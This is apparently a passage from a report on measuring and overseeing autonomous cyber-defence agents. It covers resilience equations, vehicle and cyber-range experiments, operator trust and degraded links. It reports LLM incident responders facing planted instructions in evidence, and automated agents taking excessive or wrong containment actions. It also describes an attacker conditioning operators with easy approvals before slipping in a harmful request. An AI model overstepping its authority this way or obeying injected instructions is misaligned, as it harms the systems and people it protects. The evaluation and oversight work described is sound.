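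The share of function kept combines several of these effects. Slow detection, slow recovery and needless shutdowns all reduce it.

### The performance curve

Kott, Weisman and Vandekerckhove (2023), in *Mathematical Modeling of Cyber Resilience*, develop this idea for a military supply vehicle. Their work is part of a US Army Research Laboratory project on measuring cyber resilience, the ability of a system to resist an attack and recover from it. They define functionality, $F(t)$, as the rate at which the vehicle accomplishes its mission at time $t$. For a truck delivering cargo, this might be its speed along the route. The area under the curve of $F(t)$ is then what the truck has accomplished, here the distance covered.

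The project's resilience measure compares a run under attack with a baseline run without one:

$$R=\frac{\int_{t_0}^{T}F_{\text{attack}}(t)\,dt}{\int_{t_0}^{T}F_{\text{baseline}}(t)\,dt}.$$

A truck that would normally average 60 km/h but averages 45 km/h under attack has $R=0.75$. The baseline run uses the same truck on the same route, so a steep hill doesn't count against the defence.

$R$ depends heavily on the period chosen. If an attack stops the truck for 15 minutes, $R$ is 0 over those 15 minutes but about 0.97 over an eight-hour mission. Operators comparing two agents therefore have to fix the period beforehand.

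#### Malware against "bonware"

$R$ doesn't show whether a vehicle lost function slowly or recovered quickly. Kott, Weisman and Vandekerckhove therefore model the curve as a contest between malware and "bonware", their word for everything on the vehicle that resists the attack or repairs its effects. Bonware includes defensive software and also physical features, such as a cooling system that keeps the engine from overheating when malware falsifies the temperature readings. In rearranged form, their equation is

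$$\frac{dF}{dt}=B(t)\,[F_N-F(t)]-M(t)\,F(t).$$

- $F(t)$ is functionality at time $t$, and $dF/dt$ is how fast it is changing.
- $F_N$ is normal functionality, which they treat as constant.
- $M(t)$ is the impact of the malware, the fraction of the remaining function that it removes per unit of time.
- $B(t)$ is the impact of the bonware, the fraction of the lost function that it restores per unit of time.

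If $M$ and $B$ are constant, functionality moves towards a steady level:

$$F(t)=F_\infty+[F(0)-F_\infty]\,e^{-(M+B)t},\qquad F_\infty=F_N\,\frac{B}{M+B}.$$

The vehicle therefore never fully recovers while the malware is active. In the long run it loses a fraction $M/(M+B)$ of its normal function. (The published formula for this loss divides by $F_\infty$ instead of $F_N$, which contradicts the solution and looks like a misprint.)

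The researchers fit the model to an invented but typical performance curve, which makes a convenient worked example. The vehicle starts at full function, so $F_N=F(0)=1$. For the first 69.5 seconds, $M=0.025$ and $B=0.005$ per second. The steady level is $0.005/0.030$, or about 0.17, and at the end of this phase

$$F(69.5)=0.17+0.83\,e^{-0.030\times 69.5}\approx 0.27.$$

The defence then becomes stronger than the attack, with $M=0.005$ and $B=0.088$. The steady level rises to about 0.95, and the vehicle recovers to about 91% of normal function by 100 seconds. The area under the whole curve gives $R\approx 0.58$.

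With no defence ($B=0$ throughout), the model gives an estimate of $R\approx 0.38$, so the bonware preserved about 20 percentage points of normal function. This assumes that the malware would have weakened at 69.5 seconds anyway. If it weakened only because the defence removed part of it, then without the defence $M$ would have stayed at 0.025, but $R$ would still have been about 0.37.

Not all of the 20 points come from the agent, because $B$ also includes the cooling system and everything else that helps. To measure the agent's contribution, a team would have to run the same attack on the same vehicle with the agent switched off.

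The curves of real attacks are also less smooth than this one. In another version of the model, the malware and the bonware succeed at random moments, which gives jagged curves like those of single incidents. The average of many simulated runs approaches the smooth curve.

#### The truck experiments

*Quantitative Measurement of Cyber Resilience* (2023) reports the project's experiments with trucks. The trucks and the terrain were simulated in a game engine, connected to real electronic control units (the small computers that run a vehicle's parts) from a Toyota test kit. An automated driver followed the route. The researchers varied four things:

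- **Truck:** light, medium or heavy.
- **Terrain:** flat road, flat off-road, hills, steady climb or steady descent.
- **Cargo:** none, light, medium or heavy.
- **Attack:** none, or an attack on the fan controller, the engine controller or the suspension controller.

They ran each of the 240 combinations 30 times, or 7,200 runs in total, with random lapses in the driver's attention. The fan attack kept the cooling fan running, which took power from the engine. The suspension attack made the truck appear to tilt, so it went into a safe mode with fewer gears. The engine attack made performance erratic. The test bed could defend a controller by reinstalling its software while the truck was moving, with a backup controller running the engine in the meantime.

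$R$ varied plausibly across conditions. Under the engine attack, it was lower with heavier cargo on some terrains but hardly varied with cargo on the flat road. The fan attack did less damage on average than the engine attack, and tended to do more damage when the cargo was light. In one set of fitted results, $B$ was at least ten times $M$, which by the steady-state formula means a lasting loss of at most about 9% of normal function.

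The experiments support $R$ as a measure, but they don't show how effective the defence was, because none of the 240 combinations included an attack without a defence. The equipment also only approximated a generic military vehicle. *An Experimentation Infrastructure for Quantitative Measurements of Cyber Resilience* (2023), which describes the equipment, argues that a reasonable approximation was enough for developing the method. That is fair for testing a measure, but a buyer choosing between two agents would need a closer match to the actual vehicle.

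### Strong attackers and weak ones

Ligo, Kott and Linkov (2021), in *How to Measure Cyber Resilience of an Autonomous Agent*, had already pointed out that the area measure is flawed because it depends on the strength of the attack as well as the resilience of the system. A vehicle might keep 95% of its function against a clumsy attacker and 60% against a skilled one a week later, even though its defences had not changed. An operator who looked only at the scores might conclude that the agent had got worse.

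One proposal is to plot functionality against the adversary's cumulative effort instead of time, so that operators can compare two systems after equal effort. In a staged test, a team could measure effort by the attacker's working hours or computing costs. Effort is much harder to measure for a real enemy, because most of it is invisible and a skilled attacker's hour isn't equal to a beginner's. A practical alternative is to replay the same set of attacks against every version of the agent, and add new ones as enemies improve.

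Ligo and colleagues would also rather measure mission success than technical performance. They cite a military simulation in which an attack halved a system's performance without significantly affecting the mission, as measured by indicators such as the number of flights flown. An agent that shut down services to prevent that loss of performance might have harmed the mission more than the attack did. However, it is difficult to trace how each computer contributes to a mission, especially when the mission needs different functions at different stages.

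### The Cyber Coalition 2022 trial

At least one randomised trial has tested AICA. The early prototype AICAproto21 could handle only a few scenarios, because its builders had concentrated on the framework and left automated reasoning for later. They also warned that running its several software packages together might overload a small computer, such as a drone's.

*Evaluation of an Autonomous Intelligent Cyberdefense Agent* (Blakely, Billings and colleagues, 2023) describes a test of a prototype at Cyber Coalition, a NATO exercise in Estonia, in November 2022. Six teams set up computer systems for an imaginary military base, kept its small power grid running and attacked one another. The researchers randomly chose three teams to receive the prototype and judged the results by the teams' own reports and by total system uptime.

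According to Argonne National Laboratory, which developed the prototype, all six teams kept their grids online, so that outcome couldn't distinguish the teams with the prototype from those without it. Blakely and colleagues found that the prototype's automated responses and its interactions with operators needed further work. Argonne says the software collected data, mapped the network and advised its users, so the trial tested something closer to an assistant than an agent acting alone.

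With only six teams, even the clearest possible ranking would have been weak evidence that the prototype made a difference. There are 20 ways to choose three teams out of six, so if the prototype had no effect, the three teams that had it would still take the top three places by chance in one trial out of 20. They would take either the top three or the bottom three in one trial out of ten.

The teams' results weren't independent either. If the prototype had saved a team time, that team could have spent it attacking others, which would have lowered the other teams' uptime and exaggerated the prototype's benefit. The self-reports may also be biased, because people who know they have a new tool may rate it by their expectations. The trial was useful for finding faults in the prototype, but it can't establish whether AICA improves defence.

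### Evaluations in 2025 and 2026

*A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test from Sweden, with 134 two-hour episodes on a network of 37 virtual machines. An automated attacker tried to take over computers, and in some episodes simulated staff sent email and opened files. The defender could shut a computer down or cut it off from other parts of the network.

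Each defender's score was a total of penalties, so lower is better. Each compromised computer added a penalty based on how much its secrecy and accuracy mattered. Each computer the defender shut down added a penalty based on how much its availability mattered, and isolating a computer instead added half that penalty.

The table gives average costs in the episodes with simulated staff. The "roaming" attacker explored widely, while the "direct" attacker headed for a payroll server.

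| Defender | Roaming: breaches | Roaming: defence | Roaming: total | Direct: breaches | Direct: defence | Direct: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10,875 | 0 | 10,875 | 2,883 | 0 | 2,883 |
| Act on every alert | 2,050 | 10,107 | 12,157 | 1,479 | 8,046 | 9,525 |
| Agent trained on perfect alerts | 1,815 | 12,456 | 14,270 | 1,435 | 11,770 | 13,205 |
| Agent trained on faulty alerts | 3,032 | 5,565 | 8,597 | 1,655 | 4,157 | 5,812 |
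| People | 1,806 | 1,069 | 2,875 | 2,141 | 815 | 2,956 |

Every automated defender reduced the harm from breaches, but most caused more harm than they prevented. Against the direct attacker, doing nothing was better than using any of them. On these averages, breaches would have to count about 3.4 times as much for the best agent to do as well as doing nothing against that attacker.

Adding simulated staff raised the best agent's total cost against the direct attacker by about 80%. False alarms caused much of the trouble. With staff at work, each 30-second check had a 3.3% chance of producing a false alert for any given attack step, or about eight false alerts per step in two hours.

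People did far better against the roaming attacker and about as well as doing nothing against the direct one. Only five people took part, two against the roaming attacker and three against the direct one, so the exact averages mean little. But their defence costs were so much lower that their restraint probably wasn't luck. They had two hours, so the result doesn't show how people would handle an attack that lasts seconds.

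#### Language models that act too readily

Nyberg and colleagues' agents learned by trial and error in a simulator. In *OpenSec*, Barnes (2026) tested four language models as incident responders and found a similar lack of restraint. Each model handled 40 simulated incidents of up to 15 steps and could search logs and emails, isolate a computer, block a web domain or reset a user's account. The attacker had planted instructions in some of the evidence.

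Whenever the models acted, they correctly identified the real threat, but they often acted against innocent targets as well. The share of incidents with at least one wrong action ranged from 45% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 82.5% for GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 first acted at step 4 on average, and Sonnet 4.5 between steps 10 and 11, so a team that rewarded quick containment would have preferred GPT-5.2.

Sonnet 4.5's advantage is smaller than it looks, because it took no containment action in 37.5% of incidents. Counting only the incidents in which each model acted, Sonnet 4.5 took a wrong action in 72%, DeepSeek 3.2 in 70%, Gemini 3 in 77% and GPT-5.2 in 82.5%. Barnes's overall reward did not penalise failing to contain a threat and capped the penalties for wrong actions, so a model could score well by acting against nearly everything.

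Newer models have replaced all four, so the percentages are probably out of date, but the measures are still useful. Barnes's "blast radius" is the number of wrong containment actions for each correct one. Another measure is the share of actions that the model took only after checking trusted evidence about the target. That share was between 37.5% and 54.2%.

### From the simulator to a live network

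An agent that scores well in a simulator can do badly on a real network. *FOE-Dreamer* (2026) cites experiments in which success rates fell as low as 66% when agents moved from a simulator to an emulated network, which runs real software on virtual machines. A live network differs even more from a simulator because it has real staff and attackers.

*Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop of 25 specialists, attributes the difference partly to simulated computers, users and attackers behaving unlike real ones. If a simulator has no ordinary users, an agent may learn a defence that works but disrupts everyone's normal traffic, and if the simulated attacker is predictable, the defence may work only against that attacker.

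The rest comes from how designers represent the agent's task. In many simulators, the agent and the attacker take turns, and the agent sees a short, tidy summary of the network. On a real network, hundreds of programs run at once and messages arrive late or out of order. Designers also have to reduce everything the organisation cares about to a single score, and an agent will pursue that score even where it poorly matches the organisation's needs.

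The Swedish test illustrates both problems. The agent that trained with a 1% rate of wrong and missing alerts did much better overall than the one that trained on perfect alerts, though the real alerts were less accurate than those in either agent's training. Some of the agents' shutdown commands never ran because a queue was full. An early version of the isolation command also blocked alerts from the isolated computer, so the agent could no longer detect anything on it. At one stage the simulated staff kept switching computers back on after the agent had shut them down.

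None of these evaluations took place on a live network. An operations team could begin testing on one by running the agent without authority to act and comparing its proposals with what the staff did. This would be an easy way to find false alarms, but it wouldn't show whether the proposed actions would have stopped an intruder. To test that, the team could take a group of similar machines, give the agent authority to act on a random half of them, and stage the same attacks on both halves. The comparison would still depend on how closely the staged attacks resembled real ones.

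### A month without attacks

If an agent reports no attacks for a month, there may have been none, the agent may have deterred the adversary, or the agent may have missed an intruder who is still there. The vehicle functions normally in all three cases, so $R$ is close to 1 and can't be used to judge how the agent would handle an attack. Ligo and colleagues suggest treating resilience as undefined when the adversary makes no effort.

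Researchers can make this mistake even when they run the attacks themselves. In several early rounds, a fault left the automated attacker doing almost nothing, and Nyberg and colleagues credited the defending agents with blocking it. They discovered the error only when they compared the agents with a defender that did nothing. After that, they began each day with an undefended round to confirm that the attacker worked.

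Operators can use a quiet month to measure how much the agent disrupts normal service. If independent evidence confirms that there was no attack, every alarm was false and any interruption the agent caused had no benefit. The team can also stage attacks to measure detection and recovery. Suppose the agent reduces normal function by 0.5% on every mission and preserves 20 percentage points of function when there is an attack. It is worth having if the enemy attacks more than one mission in 40. If attacks are rarer, the operators might reduce the agent's authority or, if its false alarms have a common cause, consider updating it.

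### An agent that stops every intrusion by shutting services down

An agent could achieve a perfect record of blocked attacks by shutting down any computer that shows signs of attack, but the vehicle might then never reach its destination. The performance curve reflects this failure, since $R$ is 0 for a truck that doesn't move. An enemy could also stop a vehicle with such an agent by setting off false alarms, without defeating its defences.

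Sometimes a shutdown is right all the same. Malware that copies a truck's orders without affecting its driving leaves $R$ at 1 if $F$ measures only speed. The operators therefore need to score secrecy as well. The Army project allows for several objectives by calculating a resilience $R_i$ for each and taking a weighted average, with weights $u_i$ that add up to 1:

$$R=\sum_i u_i R_i.$$

Suppose a truck with an agent is attacked and scores 0.4 for delivery and 1.0 for secrecy, because the agent shut down most of the truck's computers. Without the agent, it would have scored 0.9 and 0.2. If both objectives count equally, the agent raises the overall score from 0.55 to 0.70. If delivery has a weight of 0.8 and secrecy 0.2, the score falls from 0.76 to 0.52 with the agent. The agent lowers the overall score whenever the weight on delivery exceeds about 0.62.

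Experts have to choose the weights, and they should do so before the mission so that nobody can later pick weights that favour the agent. A weighted average can also hide a critical failure, because a good score for secrecy may make up for a truck losing its brakes. For functions like braking, the team should set a minimum score that has to be met regardless of the other scores.

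## How well people judge the agent

Operators can have good measurements of an agent and still rely on it too much or too little. When deciding whether to approve a shutdown, they mostly go by how much they trust the agent and seldom work through Bayes' rule.

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, reviewed research on how people come to trust machines and defined trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. In their account, people's beliefs about a system shape their trust in it, trust shapes their intention to rely on it, and circumstances affect whether they do. An operator may trust an agent but have no time to set it up, or distrust it but let it act because the radio is down. The share of proposals that operators approve is therefore a poor measure of their trust.

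### Calibrated trust

Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Overtrust leads to over-reliance. For example, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* didn't step in when its navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Distrust leads to under-reliance, as when operators in paper mills rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

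Calibration can fail in less obvious ways. An operator may notice that an agent has become much worse but trust it only slightly less, which Lee and See call poor resolution. Trust can also lack specificity, as when an operator has one overall opinion of an agent that is excellent at blocking web addresses but poor at judging when to isolate a server.

To calibrate their trust, operators need to know about the system's:

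- **Performance:** what it does, and how reliably. For the agent on the vehicle, this includes its record in staged attacks.
- **Process:** how it works, and whether its methods suit the situation. Operators should know, for instance, that it treats any unscheduled network scan as hostile.
- **Purpose:** what its designers built it for, and whether the team is using it for that. An agent designed for office networks may not know that a vehicle needs its steering controller.

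Trust based on only one of these is fragile. An operator who knows only that the agent has a good record cannot explain its first failure. If the operator also knows how the agent works, they may see that the failure came from an out-of-date maintenance schedule.

### Learning to trust an agent when attacks are rare

Kott expects trust to grow gradually and to depend on evidence that the agent does "the right things, for the right reasons". He wants the agent to help by communicating what it is doing, how it decides and what information it used. In Lee and See's terms, this covers the agent's performance and process but not its purpose. That purpose changes if malware takes over the agent, however obvious it may seem for a machine built to fight malware.

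A larger difficulty is that operators may see very few serious attacks. If a vehicle meets two a year, its agent would need 30 years to build a record of 60 successes in a row, and even then a failure rate of 5% would still be just about plausible. A fleet of 30 vehicles with identical agents could build the same record in one year, but only if the team left the agents unchanged.

Routine events show operators only how the agent handles routine events, and an operator whose trust lacks specificity will apply the lesson to everything else. The team therefore has to give operators experience of other events through staged attacks and replays of real ones. It could stop each replay before the agent acts and ask the operators to predict what the agent will do and why. Wrong predictions would show where the operators misunderstand the agent, even if it then does well.

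Trust also takes time to catch up with changes in the agent. Lee and See report that a first-order differential equation describes this lag fairly well. The simplest version is

$$\frac{dT}{dt}=\frac{C(t)-T(t)}{\tau},$$

where $T$ is trust, $C$ is the capability that the operator observes and $\tau$ is a time constant. If a faulty update cuts $C$ from 0.95 to 0.50 overnight and $\tau$ is ten days, trust is still about 0.67 ten days later. In one study, a time-series model of this kind accounted for 60% to 86% of the variation in how much operators relied on automation. But those operators could see the faults. In a month without attacks, the operator of a cyber-defence agent may observe no drop in $C$ at all.

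Under-reliance can also sustain itself, because operators who take over a task can't see how well the automation would have done it. This may be why trust in the experiments didn't fully recover after the automation improved. An operations centre could avoid this by keeping the agent running without authority to act, as in a trial, while people do the task.

### Users who aren't cyber defenders

Both the remote team and the people who operate the defended equipment have to judge the agent. In the "Human Interactions" chapter of *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber Defense Agent (AICA)* (2023), Holder, Chen and colleagues argue that these operators are AICA's primary users. A drone crew, for example, may know little about malware or AI and may be unable to reach anyone who does.

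The crew has knowledge that the agent lacks. In combat, it may be better to tolerate malware for a few minutes than to lose the drone's video while soldiers on the ground depend on it. To decide, the crew has to understand what the agent is about to do to the drone. Holder and colleagues recommend a framework with three levels of information. The examples here are invented:

| Level | What the agent conveys | Message to a drone crew |
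|---|---|---|
| 1 | Its current actions and plans | "Restarting the video radio in 30 seconds" |
| 2 | Its reasoning | "An unknown program is sending data through that radio" |
| 3 | Likely outcomes and their uncertainty | "Video should return in four minutes, but one restart in five takes longer" |

Holder and colleagues cite experiments in which more information about an agent helped people calibrate their trust, but also evidence that a high level of transparency can cause overtrust. Information about uncertainty increased people's workload in some studies but not in others. When an agent learns or receives updates, users may keep expecting its old behaviour.

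People also differ in how readily they trust machines, but it isn't clear which kind of person makes the better supervisor, so selecting operators by personality test would be premature. In a 2021 experiment that Holder and colleagues cite, people more inclined to trust machines were more likely to trust an image classifier, particularly when it was wrong. But Lee and See describe a 1993 study in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of its failures, while those who scored low detected 18.7%.

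Holder and colleagues recommend that designers study users' work before building anything and test each version with those users. The advice is sensible, but the experiments behind it mostly involved other kinds of automation, and they can't show how a crew under fire would use a Level 3 message.

### An AI companion in a working operations centre

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the most direct evidence on security analysts. Two of the researchers worked as analysts in a university's security operations centre for about 14 months and built an AI companion there. It investigated alerts using read-only tools, gave a verdict and drafted the report that an analyst would file. In the last four months, other experienced analysts could choose to use it. Six did, on 108 alerts, and three of them handled 100 of these.

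The analysts used at least part of the companion's text in 98 of the 108 reports (91%), but they kept its verdict in only 72 (67%) and its recommendation in 74 (69%). The published counts imply this breakdown:

| Companion's verdict | Alerts | Analyst filed benign | Analyst filed uncertain | Analyst filed malicious | Recommendation removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 38 | 38 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
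| Uncertain | 40 | 26 | 12 | 2 | 24 |
| Malicious | 30 | 7 | 1 | 22 | 10 |

These analysts didn't approve everything. They downgraded seven cases from malicious to benign. In one, the companion had clearly mistaken a malware sample mentioned in the alert's background notes for one found on the computer. The researchers regarded the other six as judgement calls.

Local knowledge explains many of the other disagreements. Of the 26 uncertain alerts that analysts closed as benign, 15 concerned the same kind of network tunnel. This kind of tunnel looks suspicious on its own but is normal at a university where students run their own devices.

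The first row is less reassuring, because the analysts agreed with all 38 of the companion's benign verdicts and nobody independently checked them. The verdicts may all have been right, but a wrong one would have been a missed intrusion, the mistake that matters most. Without that check, we can't tell from the study how often analysts accept wrong recommendations. The analysts also chose which alerts to give the companion, and may have chosen the easy ones.

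At first the analysts used the companion on only three alerts in more than four weeks. It described the results of its database searches in words, and one analyst insisted on repeating the searches by hand. The researchers then added automatic screenshots of the pages it had consulted. Over the next two months the analysts used it on 105 alerts and kept at least some of the screenshots in 90% of their reports. Banstola and colleagues conclude that analysts adopt output they can check quickly. Three alerts are a weak baseline, but the explanation makes sense because a language model can generate a false sentence about a search result, and this one could not generate images.

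A screenshot shows that a search took place and what it returned, but not whether the result is relevant. In the mistaken malware case, the companion had looked up the sample in a public malware database. The database page was genuine, but the sample was unrelated to the computer under investigation.

The companion could not change anything on the network, so a bad investigation only wasted time. Operators of an agent that can isolate computers might be more careful because mistakes do more harm, or less careful because they have only seconds to decide.

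### Missed failures and alert fatigue

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking other evidence. Much of the evidence that Lee and See review comes from simulated aircraft cockpits. People who monitored highly reliable automation while doing other tasks often missed its failures, whereas people with no other tasks detected almost all of them. Experiments with experienced pilots and with rare failures gave the same pattern, although researchers had suspected that the cause might be inexperienced participants or unrealistically frequent failures.

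Some of this probably applies to security analysts, who also divide their attention. However, an analyst may need to investigate for an hour to discover that an agent's verdict is mistaken, whereas anyone who checks a failed engine gauge can see that something is wrong. Having no other tasks might therefore help an analyst less than it helped the participants in those studies.

An operator who misses an occasional failure may still be judging the agent well. Lee and See mention the possibility that people balance the effort of monitoring against the chance of a failure, and that the best balance lets some failures through. To tell whether its operators have struck a good balance, an operations team needs to know how often the agent errs and how much harm its errors do.

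Alert fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from handling too many alerts, most of them false. If 1 alert in 500 is real, an analyst who closes every alert unread is right 99.8% of the time, so the analyst gets almost no feedback that rewards care. An agent can reduce the number of alerts that reach people, but if it needs approval for every action, the analyst has a new queue of proposals that are usually right.

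Dykstra points out that attackers can exploit both conditions. They can time an intrusion for a flood of alerts, or take advantage of a reviewer tired from approving many small changes. They can also get the agent to present a harmful action as urgent. The team therefore has to defend operators' attention, much as it defends the radio link.

*AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) concludes that the evidence does not yet support fully autonomous AI decisions in security-critical work, partly because people know the context and can recognise unfamiliar threats. Both are advantages, as the network tunnels showed, but only if the person has time to use them.

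### Competitions and games

People can also make a capable agent less effective. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) reports on how 41 of the 95 participants in a hacking contest worked with an AI assistant. The researchers also ran four autonomous agents on the same new puzzles. Agents that directed their own work outperformed most of the human teams and came second overall.

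This gives some support to Kott's doubts about people intervening in an agent's work, but contest conditions favour autonomous agents. Correct answers are easy to recognise, and a failed attempt doesn't take down a hospital's network. Defenders of real networks often can't tell whether they were right, and doing nothing may be their best move.

In the October 2026 experiment in *Bounded Reasoning*, 80 paid volunteers recruited online each played 40 rounds as the defender, choosing one of six points in a network to protect. Half of them saw an AI model's estimates of where the attacker might move next. Participants made the final choice in every round and then learned what the attacker had done. The game can test whether people use an AI's estimates well, but supervising an agent that acts by itself is a different task. Operators also rarely get 40 prompt, accurate results in a row to help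 them learn when the estimates are reliable.

### Explanations can raise confidence without raising accuracy

An explanation may make people trust a system more whether or not the system deserves it. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) tested AI that helps specialists find brief awakenings in sleep recordings. The specialists rated their trust in the AI at 7.3 on average without explanations and 8.8 with them, slightly above the 8.4 they gave for confidence in their own manual work. One participant had high trust but below-par results, which the researchers took as a strong sign of misplaced trust. The risk could be greater for security analysts, because an adversary may try to produce evidence that the AI will explain convincingly.

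*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (2026) reports that the style of explanation affected analysts' accuracy, workload and trust. It recommends giving experienced analysts explanations they can manipulate, such as ones that show what would have to change for the AI to reach a different verdict. For example, an operator might learn that the agent would have ignored a network scan if the scan had been on the maintenance calendar, and could then check whether someone forgot to enter it.

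Another approach is to give people data to compare with the AI's explanation. In the user studies for *ContextBuddy* (2025), participants classified intrusion alerts using AI explanations and historical statistics calculated without the AI. The researchers included the statistics to keep participants from passively accepting the AI's evidence. For instance, if an agent calls a two-gigabyte transfer abnormal, an operator could see from the statistics that the same server sends three gigabytes on most nights.

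### Remedies

**Stated confidence** may help only some operators decide which proposals to check. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes a 2020 experiment, not specific to security, in which 72 people saw an AI's confidence scores. Their trust rose and fell with the scores, but their final decisions were no more accurate. One plausible reason is that knowing when the AI is unsure helps only someone who knows something the AI doesn't. The university analysts often had such knowledge, and they settled most of the uncertain alerts themselves. Stated confidence should therefore be more useful to an analyst who knows the network than to a drone crew.

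The analysts also deleted the companion's statement of uncertainty from 26 of their reports. They had probably resolved the uncertainty in many of these cases, but a later reader can't tell whether they did or just ignored it. An analyst who deletes such a statement should have to record what resolved the uncertainty.

**A required second review** helps most when the second reviewer judges the action before seeing the first reviewer's answer. If each reviewer independently misses half of the agent's mistakes, together they miss a quarter, but if the second follows the first, they still miss half and the team has spent twice the time. Their judgements also aren't independent if both read the same misleading summary, so the second reviewer should start from the underlying evidence. Because a second review delays the action, it suits rare and irreversible actions such as wiping a server.

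**Planted errors** test the operator, unlike the planted tests that check the agent. The team occasionally inserts a wrong proposal among the real ones, and a separate program stops the action if the operator approves it. This gives operators practice at finding mistakes and measures how often they catch them, which the team needs to know to decide whether asking for approval is worthwhile. Because errors are planted only occasionally, a precise measurement takes a long time. If an operator catches 14 of 20 planted errors, the measured catch rate is 70%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 46% to 88%.

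Errors planted to test operators make the agent look worse than it is. The team should reveal each one soon afterwards, or operators may start refusing good proposals. The errors also have to resemble the agent's real mistakes, because catching absurd ones is little evidence that operators would catch real ones.

**Rotation** has some indirect support from the cockpit experiments, where people with no other duties missed few failures. This suggests having one analyst at a time watch the agent and do nothing else, and changing over before attention fades, instead of asking everyone to watch it alongside other work. The experiments don't show how long each shift should be.

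**Practice at manual work** has better evidence. In a flight simulation that Lee and See describe, participants flew and managed fuel while automation watched the engines. Those who took over the engine monitoring for ten minutes were substantially better at detecting automation failures afterwards. Analysts could similarly investigate a batch of alerts by hand each week. This would maintain their ability to judge the agent's decisions, but not to replace it in a fast attack, because they can't practise responding in a fraction of a second.

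Manual work also gives people the local knowledge to correct an AI. The university's analysts had all spent at least six months in the centre before they used the companion. New recruits who worked with it from their first day might never learn that students often set up network tunnels.

### After 200 correct actions, a wrong one

Suppose an operator approves 200 of an agent's proposals in a row, all of them correct, and then approves one that is wrong. Whether the operator was careless depends largely on how the wrong proposal differs from the others.

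In the first version of the case, all 201 proposals are to block web addresses, and the last address belongs to the company that runs the payroll. After 200 successes, a simple estimate of the chance that the next proposal is wrong is 1 in 202, or about 0.5%, so the operator's trust is well founded. Spending five minutes checking each proposal would have taken nearly 17 hours and caught one mistake, which someone can reverse in a minute once the payroll staff complain. The team would do better to let the agent block addresses without asking and check a sample afterwards.

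In the second version, the first 200 proposals are to block web addresses and the last is to delete a customer database. The agent's record provides very little evidence about whether the deletion is right, and approving it because of that record would be overtrust. Operators may be more likely to make this mistake if both kinds of proposal appear as two lines of text above the same button. A separate program could compare each proposal with earlier ones and add a note such as "first deletion this agent has proposed". The operator would then know which of the 201 proposals to spend five minutes checking or show to a second person.

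Both versions assume the operator knows the first 200 actions were correct, but often the operator knows only that nobody complained. An unnecessary block on an obscure address may go unnoticed for months, and so may an intruder the agent decided to ignore. The team needs to investigate some of the 200 before treating them as a record of success.

An operator who learns of the mistake may overreact. Lee and See report that people's trust in a system tends to depend mostly on its worst behaviour, and that a small unpredictable fault can reduce trust more than a large constant one. An operator who can't explain the mistake may start refusing good proposals of every kind. But if the team traces the mistake to an old list of suppliers, the operator can be wary of blocks involving suppliers and still trust the agent's other proposals.

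An attacker could also have arranged the sequence. The attacker visits 200 obviously malicious addresses from an infected computer, which gives the agent a run of easy successes and gets the operator used to approving its requests. The attacker then plants evidence that leads the agent to propose cutting off the server that stores the security logs. A sudden run of easy approvals is therefore a reason to examine the next unusual request more closely.

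## What operators can know over a degraded link

Examining an unusual request takes evidence, and the operators of a remote vehicle get most of theirs over a link that an enemy may be attacking. Engineers call such a link "degraded", a word that covers at least five conditions:

| Condition | What happens | What the operators lose |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Messages arrive, but only a few bits per second get through | Detail, such as the log behind a summary |
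| Intermittent | The link works only some of the time | Timeliness, because reports and orders both arrive late |
| Absent | Nothing gets through in either direction | All new information, and all control beyond the rules they set beforehand |
| Watched | Messages arrive, but an adversary can detect or read them | The freedom to ask, because any exchange may expose the agent |
| Forged | Messages arrive, but an adversary may have written, altered or replayed them | Confidence in what they read |

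The team needs to know which condition it faces because the remedies conflict. Sending every message three times helps when jamming destroys some of them, but it makes the agent easier to find on a watched link. Staying silent protects the agent there, but the operators can't tell its silence from an absent link. Malware that controls the vehicle's radio computer can cause any of the five conditions and switch between them.

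In *Towards an Active, Autonomous and Intelligent Cyber Defense of Military Systems*, Theron, Kott and colleagues (2018) expect that operators can fully analyse an isolated system's condition only when it is back at base. Anything operators conclude about its condition during the mission is therefore provisional.

An agent that needs a stable link to make its decisions should probably not go on such a vehicle. *Toward Intelligent Autonomous Agents for Cyber Defense* (Kott, Thomas and colleagues, 2018) reports on a NATO workshop held in Prague in October 2017. Two participants, Ryan Thomas and Martin Drašar, question whether such an agent is worth the extra training and certification. Their doubt would apply today to an agent that sends its data to a language model in a distant data centre. An agent that decides on board and uses the link only for reports and advice loses much less when the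 link fails.

### Eleven kilobytes an hour

Suppose the vehicle's link carries 300 bits per second and opens for five minutes every hour. In each hour it can carry

$$300\ \text{bit/s}\times 300\ \text{s}=90{,}000\ \text{bits}=11{,}250\ \text{bytes}.$$

A 10-megabyte log would take 889 hours, or about 37 days, to send. Compressed to a tenth of its size, it would still take nearly four days, and the agent would keep adding to it. If the agent logs one event per second, the link can carry about three bytes per event. The full log therefore has to stay on the vehicle, and the agent has to choose what to send.

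The agent can reasonably send the items with the highest value per byte first. Let $v_i$ be the harm the operators could prevent by receiving item $i$ now instead of an hour later, and let $b_i$ be its size in bytes. The agent ranks items by $v_i/b_i$. Suppose a 200-byte request for permission is worth 10 units and a 1,250-byte action record is worth 15. The request scores 0.05 per byte and the record 0.012, so the agent sends the request first even though the record is worth more.

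For the vehicle, this might give the following order, with invented sizes:

1. **A signed sign of life** (100 bytes), with the time, a sequence number and the 32-byte hash that protects the log against unnoticed tampering.
2. **Requests with deadlines** (200 bytes each).
3. **Irreversible actions and blocks still in force** (100 bytes each), because operators may have to work around them.
4. **Signed measurements of the software** (1,000 bytes). These move up the list if the operators suspect a compromise.
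5. **Counts of what the agent left out** (200 bytes).
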